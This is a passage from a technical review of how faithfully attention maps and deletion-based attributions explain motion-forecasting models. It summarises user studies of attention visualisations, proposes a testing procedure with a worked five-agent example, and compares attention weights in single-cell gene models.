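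Ahmadi and colleagues give an example of how such a pattern could mislead a model. Two cars move in step until they reach a junction, where one is about to turn left. A model that relies on the correlation may predict that this car will keep following the other, and a self-driving car that acts on the forecast could hit the turning car.

But an agent can also worsen a single forecast without any flaw in the model. If most drivers stop for a pedestrian at the kerb, a model should usually predict a stop, and that pedestrian will be a Confounding Agent whenever a driver carries on. Jost and colleagues use the true path to pick out the helpful agents afterwards. Even if every agent pushed the forecast in a random direction, keeping only those that happened to push it towards the truth would lower the error. QEANet therefore could not have reached the 0.961-metre error by ignoring the right agents,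 because nobody knows in advance which they are.

Repeated training gives better evidence of a problem. The researchers trained QEANet five times from different random starting points and counted how many of the five models each agent helped. The counts were close to what chance would produce. If each model's answer were a coin flip, all five would agree on only about 6% of agents. When the researchers ran one trained model five times with different random numbers, the answers were highly consistent. Whether an agent helps therefore seems to be a stable property of a particular trained model, but not something that models reliably learn from the data.

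This count ignores the size of each effect. Suppose a scene has 20 agents, and all five models agree on the two that matter, but the other 18 have tiny effects whose signs vary from model to model. All five models would then agree on about three of the 20 agents, compared with one or two by chance. Weighting agents by effect size would show whether the models also disagree about the important ones.

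The same limitation affects the comparison with human labels. For MTR, causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to help, and non-causal agents were about as likely as chance. Jost and colleagues infer that the model doesn't prioritize the causal agents. Their own deletion test suggests that it does, since deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error by 62%, while deleting the non-causal ones, which are usually far more numerous, changed it by 13%. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%.

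### Limiting the information from other agents

Jost and colleagues tried to reduce the harm with a conditional information bottleneck, an extra module that compresses the encodings of surrounding agents before the model combines them with the rest of the scene. Let $X$ be the surrounding agents' encodings, $Z$ the focal agent's own, $T$ the compressed version of $X$, and $Y$ the future path. The module aims to minimize

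$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y; T \mid Z) + \beta\, I(X; T \mid Z)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;T \mid Z)$ measures how much information $T$ adds about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. The first term rewards keeping information that helps predict the path. The second penalizes all information kept about the surrounding agents, with a weight set by $\beta$. Neither term requires human labels. If the car ahead brakes, that information is new and useful, so the module should keep it despite the penalty. The exact position of a parked car behind the focal agent may be new but is rarely useful, so the module should drop it.

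The effect on accuracy was mixed. In the benchmark tests, the error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA. QEANet's error fell from 1.053 to 1.042, but it fell by a similar amount when the model was given no surrounding agents, so the improvement can't come from better use of those agents. LAformer and BeTop got slightly worse.

The module also made forecasts less sensitive to deletion. For EDA, the change in error after deleting non-causal agents dropped from 17% to 15%, and the change after deleting causal agents dropped from 73% to 66%. The second drop isn't obviously an improvement, because it means the model responds less to the agents that matter.

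In MTR, the bottleneck strengthened the effect of the causal agents that helped in all five training runs, but it didn't increase the number of causal agents that helped. Non-causal agents still helped or harmed as often as expected by chance, and separately trained models still disagreed. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the module gives a model no explicit way to infer which agents influence which others.

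### Changes in the forecast and changes in accuracy

Input removal can show what a forecast depended on, but all the Shapley values above measure effects on error. Suppose a car stops after 20 metres. The model predicts 18 metres with a pedestrian in the input and 22 metres without. Removing the pedestrian changes the forecast by 4 metres, but the error is 2 metres both times.

The reverse can't happen. If $\hat p$ and $\hat p'$ are the predicted positions with and without an agent, and $p$ is the true position, the triangle inequality gives

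$$\Big|\, \lVert \hat p - p \rVert - \lVert \hat p' - p \rVert \,\Big| \le \lVert \hat p - \hat p' \rVert$$

The error can't change by more than the forecast does; with minADE, at least one predicted path must move at least as far as the error changes. The 25% to 38% change in error that Roelofs and colleagues measured is therefore solid evidence that forecasts depended on non-causal agents, and it probably understates how far the paths moved. Makansi's study found no change in error, which is much weaker evidence that forecasts did not depend on neighbours.

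This helps to reconcile that study with the later one by Jost and colleagues. Makansi and colleagues' measurements show only that neighbours didn't make the forecasts more accurate, though they concluded that the models used only the focal agent's past. In Jost and colleagues' account, neighbours have strong effects that largely cancel out. The total benefit of neighbours on nuScenes is small in both studies. Removing all surrounding agents didn't raise the error for Trajectron++, and raised it by 6% for QEANet and 8% for LAformer. The 9% rise for XHGP is consistent with this.

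Cancellation probably isn't the whole explanation. Makansi's team took the most helpful neighbour in each scene before averaging, so harmful neighbours couldn't have cancelled it out. If Trajectron++ had gained as much from its best neighbours as QEANet does, its score should have been clearly above zero. More likely, the older models made less use of neighbours on these benchmarks, and newer models use them more but not reliably well.

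Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured how removing an object changes both a forecast and its error. They tested Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia model that predicts a car's path from camera images. In 210 nuScenes scenes, they removed one object at a time from the front camera's image, including traffic lights as well as road users, and compared the average predicted path before and after. For 49% of the objects, removal brought the best predicted path closer to the true one. Among the 360 objects with large effects on the forecast, the size of the effect had almost no correlation with the change in error (0.03). So the strength of a forecast's dependence on an object doesn't show whether that dependence is useful.

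Some of this could be noise, because the model samples its paths at random. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random numbers, only 40% of the objects that had ranked in a scene's top three stayed there. A result near 50% would also be expected if the changes in error were accidental. Running the model repeatedly on the same unedited picture would show how much the error changes from sampling alone.

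Roelofs and colleagues also compared forecasts directly, by drawing the six predicted paths on a grid of half-metre squares and measuring the overlap between the squares covered before and after deletion. By this measure too, deleting all the non-causal agents had a large effect, and deleting an equal number had the smallest. But the measure ignores speed and probability. A car that waits two seconds and then accelerates can cover the same squares as one that drives steadily, so the overlap can miss the kind of change that a pedestrian causes.

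### Does deletion create unfamiliar scenes?

An empty road is a normal scene, so deleting road users is less disruptive than deleting most of the words in a sentence. Deleting only some road users can still produce an odd scene, such as a car that slowed down for no visible reason because the pedestrian it braked for is gone. The braking also remains in the car's recorded past, so the forecast may still include a stop that the pedestrian caused.

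Roelofs and colleagues consider the unfamiliarity of the altered scenes one possible cause of their results, because forecasts changed more as they deleted a larger share of the agents. Training a version of MultiPath++ with some stationary agents randomly removed reduced the average change in error from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. But each stationary agent had only a 10% chance of being removed in training, whereas the benchmark deletes about 87% of all agents, so the modest improvement doesn't rule out a larger role for unfamiliarity.

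If another of their explanations is right, the models really do depend on the deleted agents. After deletion, some forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road, although the models still had the map. The researchers suspect that the models had been using other agents to work out where one can drive. XHGP's developers had a similar suspicion about people on the pavement.

Shapley values depend more on sparse scenes than a single deletion from the full scene does. When agents are added in random order, each agent is equally likely to come at any position. With 20 agents, half the weight in each value therefore falls on scenes with fewer than ten others.

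Researchers can also replace an agent instead of removing it. Makansi and colleagues swapped a basketball player for a random one from another game and reached the same conclusions. Replacement keeps the number of players normal, although the substitute's path may pass through another player. Panda and colleagues filled the gap left by each removed object with realistic background. But they also blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so even the unedited scenes were unusual inputs.

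### What this means for attention maps

None of the three main studies tested attention weights. Jost and colleagues mention them only to explain why they chose Shapley values instead, citing Jain and Wallace. The results still limit what one can infer from an attention map.

An attention map can highlight neighbours that don't improve accuracy. PECNet uses an attention-based layer to combine information from neighbours, yet its error on the Stanford footage was the same whether or not it was given any. A plot of that layer's weights would still have shown lines to the people nearby. The plot might correctly show that the forecasts depend on those people, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model forecasts well because it accounts for interactions.

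The weights also cannot distinguish QEANet's helpful agents from its harmful ones. An agent with a high weight could be a pedestrian who improves the forecast or a parked car that makes it worse, and an engineer would need to know which before deciding what to fix.

Maps that show only the thickest lines can also hide the large combined effect of many agents with small weights. Suppose two causal agents have weights of 0.2 each and 20 other agents have 0.03 each. The map would show only the two causal agents, although the other 20 have 0.6 of the total weight. In the Waymo test, deleting all the non-causal agents changed the error almost as much as deleting the causal ones.

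Finally, checking an attention map on one trained model doesn't show that it holds for the next. Jost and colleagues found differences between models in which agents help, so two copies of a model might depend on the same cyclist while only one forecasts better because of it. But if retraining can turn a helpful agent into a harmful one, the new model has learned to use that agent differently, and a similar-looking map could accompany a different forecast.

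## How should an attention map be checked before anyone relies on it?

Checking an attention map means changing the model's inputs and weights and measuring how much the forecast changes. Looking at the map is a poor substitute. In experiments, people who saw attention maps were no better at telling whether a model was right than people who didn't. Tests on the model aren't enough to support a claim about what drives the outcome in the real world.

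### What people do with the maps

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, tested attention maps from a transformer that answers questions about pictures. Each map shows the model's attention weights on the image, averaged over the heads of the last layer. Users saw a picture and a question, predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

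| What users saw | Correct predictions, all questions (%) | When the model was right (%) | When the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Attention map | 56.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Attention map from a selected head, plus error map | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| Map trained to match where people look, plus error map | 60.1 | 65.2 | 55.1 |

The attention map alone made no difference. Users tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the picture that a person would look at. But the maps matched human attention almost as closely when the model was wrong, with an average rank correlation of 0.31 for incorrect answers and 0.32 for correct ones. In one example, the map highlights a dump truck, but the model labels it a pickup.

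The error maps come from a second network that learned to predict when the first would fail. They raised users' accuracy by about 3 points. With the selected head, though, users got better at spotting wrong answers but worse at recognizing right ones, so they had partly just become more sceptical. No group saw an error map alone, so the attention maps may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

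The map trained to match where people look correlated with human attention almost as strongly when the model was wrong (0.54) as when it was right (0.57). In motion forecasting, Baden's team trained attention weights to follow a formula for human intuition, so those weights could also look human when the forecast is wrong.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort 1,000 article abstracts by type of study. The experts saw a transformer's suggested label, its probability and, in most conditions, words highlighted by attention weight. They rated the probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, but mostly rated the highlighted words between 1.6 and 2.6. Bars under the words, which show the weights most precisely, got the lowest ratings. The ratings come from five people and don't show whether the highlights made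 the sorting more accurate. In a study of fake reviews, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants also mostly disliked highlighted words, because the highlights didn't explain why the words mattered.

Despite its title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) doesn't test attention weights. Its model, VGG-16, is an image classifier without an attention layer. Akula and Zhu use "attention" to mean heatmaps of important pixels, which they produced with five attribution methods, including relevance propagation. They randomly divided 180 people into nine groups. Five groups saw one kind of heatmap each, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the model's predictions. Everyone then judged which bird pictures the model would classify correctly.

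The heatmap groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Two of the three alternatives did help. One measures how much a concept such as stripes contributes to a prediction, and the other shows what change to the picture would have produced a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at 1.5 to 2.1 and of the three alternatives at 6.1 to 7.4. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from heatmaps.

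A larger body of evidence on heatmaps is less negative. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of those 47, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm, with some counted more than once because they had several outcomes. When the task was to judge the model, heatmaps usually helped only in cases where the model was wrong. Müller also notes that automated scores for how well a heatmap reflects the model typically don't predict whether it helps people, so even a faithful map needs to be tested with its users.

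Users can also edit an attention map to see whether highlighting a different region changes the model's answer. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), users redrew the map, and the model multiplied the new map into its image features and answered again. This test doesn't show that the original map was faithful, since the drawn map enters the model differently.

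### A procedure for a forecasting model

These experiments suggest that an engineer should test a map before showing it to anyone, although none of them involved traffic. For a model with object and type weights, such as XHGP, the test could go as follows.

1. Write down whether the map should show what the forecast depended on or which agents made it more accurate, since the two need different tests. The engineer should also specify which predicted path the map explains, and how to combine layers, heads and the two levels of weights into one line. It helps to choose the scenes at random before seeing any maps, so that nobody can pick the convincing ones.

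2. Retrain the model with equal object weights, with equal type weights, and with both, to see whether the task needs learned weights at each level (the uniform-weights test from the 2019 dispute). Then replace the weights in the original model without retraining, to see whether this particular model depends on them. Before either test, the model should beat a trivial forecast, such as one that continues at the current speed. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, shows why. A graph attention network that classified people by gene activity did slightly better than a similar network without learned attention, and its attention rankings correlated negatively with two other measures of importance. But its performance was not distinguishable from chance, so the negative correlations say little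 about attention in models that work.

3. Train several copies from different random starting points, and run the remaining steps on each. The maps may differ, but in every copy the agents with larger weights should have larger effects.

4. List the paths by which information can reach the forecast without passing through the displayed weights. In XHGP these include the focal agent's past movement and the lane vectors. If deleting an agent from the input moves the forecast by 1.2 metres and erasing its weight moves it by only 0.1, the line on the map represents little of what the agent does.

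5. Remove agents and relation types, both singly and in groups, because single removals miss agents that can stand in for each other. People walking together and cars in a queue are obvious groups to try, and Shapley values can summarize many combinations. Deleting a type that is never absent in training, such as lanes, creates an unfamiliar scene. An alternative is to replace the type's summary vector with its average over the dataset, as Kadem and Zheng describe for the outputs of attention heads. The engineer should also run the unedited scene several times, because a model that samples its paths will move the forecast a little on its own.

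6. Insert an agent that should not matter but is close enough to have a connection, such as a car parked behind a wall. Suppose it gets a weight of 0.2 and the forecast doesn't move. Then a weight of 0.2 on another agent in that scene is not, by itself, evidence of influence. If the forecast does move, the map may be right, and the model has a problem.

7. Compare attention with other methods at the same number of flagged connections, and report the average distance the forecast moves when they are removed. The comparison should include random sets of agents at similar distances and of the same relation types, because nearby agents usually matter more whatever the weights are. It should also include a ranking by distance alone. If that does as well as attention, there is no reason to show the attention map.

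### One scene with five agents

Suppose an engineer has reached step 5. The attention weights are scaled to sum to 1 over the surrounding agents, and the engineer removes each agent in turn. (The numbers are made up.)

| Agent | Attention weight | Distance the forecast moves when the agent is removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.1 m |
| B | 0.25 | 1.2 m |
| C | 0.20 | 0.0 m |
| D | 0.10 | 0.6 m |
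| E | 0.05 | 0.2 m |

Of the ten pairs of agents, five are in the same order by weight as by effect (A and C, B and C, B and D, B and E, D and E), and the other five are in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is therefore (5 − 5)/10 = 0.

The engineer can report that this forecast depended on B, and that ranking the agents by weight did not give the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone. The engineer can also say that a map highlighting only A would have been a bad guide to those effects, because removing A moves the forecast by 0.1 metres, while removing an agent at random moves it by 0.42 metres on average. A map highlighting the two agents with the most weight would look much better, since it would include B.

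These results don't show that the model ignores A. Suppose A and C are the only pedestrians, they walk side by side, and removing both moves the forecast by 1.5 metres. The forecast then depends heavily on pedestrians, who together have 0.60 of the weight, and the map is a better guide to groups than to individuals. The effects of single removals also needn't add up to the effect of removing everyone, so one can't add up the five distances and say that B accounts for 57% of the total effect.

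The result also doesn't show that attention is unreliable in this model. Five agents can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those give a tau of 0.6 or more, so even a fairly high tau in one scene could easily be luck. An average over many scenes is much more informative. Noise can also affect tau. If the unedited forecast varies by 0.15 metres between runs, A's effect can't be distinguished from C's or E's. Leaving out those two pairs removes one agreement and one disagreement, so tau stays at 0 here, but it could change in other scenes.

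The table also doesn't show whether B made the forecast more accurate or whether the real driver noticed B.

### Claims about the world

An attention map that passes every test on the model can still be wrong about what the model represents, if the model itself is wrong. This problem also arises in biology with scGPT and Geneformer, transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. Their inputs are genes, so some researchers have treated a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

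Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared attention weights with laboratory experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed in activity. The main test covered 280 experiments and 559,720 pairs of genes. The score is the probability that a gene whose activity changed ranks above one whose activity didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

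| What the ranking uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention weights (layer 13) | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies between cells | 0.881 |
| Three simple statistics about the second gene | 0.895 |
| The same three statistics plus attention | 0.895 (a change of −0.0004) |

A gene's variability predicts the outcome much better than attention does, so attention's score of 0.704 is less of a success than it might seem on its own. Variability has nothing to do with which gene the biologists turned down. It predicts well because some genes change easily whatever is done to the cell, and attention added nothing to that prediction. In a second type of cell, attention clearly beat correlation, by 0.748 to 0.658, but again added almost nothing (0.0001) to the simple statistics.

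To check whether the test could detect useful links between genes, Kendiukhov planted such links in simulated data in the journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026). Adding information about pairs raised the score by 0.45 to 0.52, so the test can detect strong links. However, the simulation had made each gene's variability uninformative, which left plenty of room for improvement. A weak signal would be harder to detect when simple statistics already score 0.895.

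In the journal version, attention didn't help predict what happens when a gene is turned down, but it had some success at identifying regulation that biologists already knew about. Its average score for nine regulatory genes was 0.65 to 0.67 in two late layers. Both results can be true because a cell may compensate for a change, so a real regulatory link may have little visible effect.

Kendiukhov also switched off parts of Geneformer, and some of those results need careful interpretation. Switching off all the heads in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704, which is also the score for layer 13's weights. If the score was measured on layer 13's weights, switching off layer 14 could not have changed it, because information flows only forward. An engineer who erases weights in a forecasting model should likewise check that the change comes earlier in the network than whatever is being measured.

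The choice of comparison can also decide the result. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with a known gene regulatory network and tried to recover that network using relevance propagation, not attention weights. When they revealed only a few of the true links, to mimic a biologist's partial knowledge, the method found those links more often than it found randomly chosen targets. But it did no better on the true network than on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. The method had picked out genes that respond strongly, but it had not identified which of them the altered gene regulated directly.

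A claim that attention weights show which road users influence drivers needs the same kind of test. The weights would have to predict whom drivers react to better than distance, speed and relation type do, since these correspond to the simple gene statistics. Unlike recorded traffic, a simulator can show what a driver would have done if a pedestrian had been absent, as in the experiments by Rahimi's team, but only for simulated road users. Staged trials on a test track could show this for real drivers.
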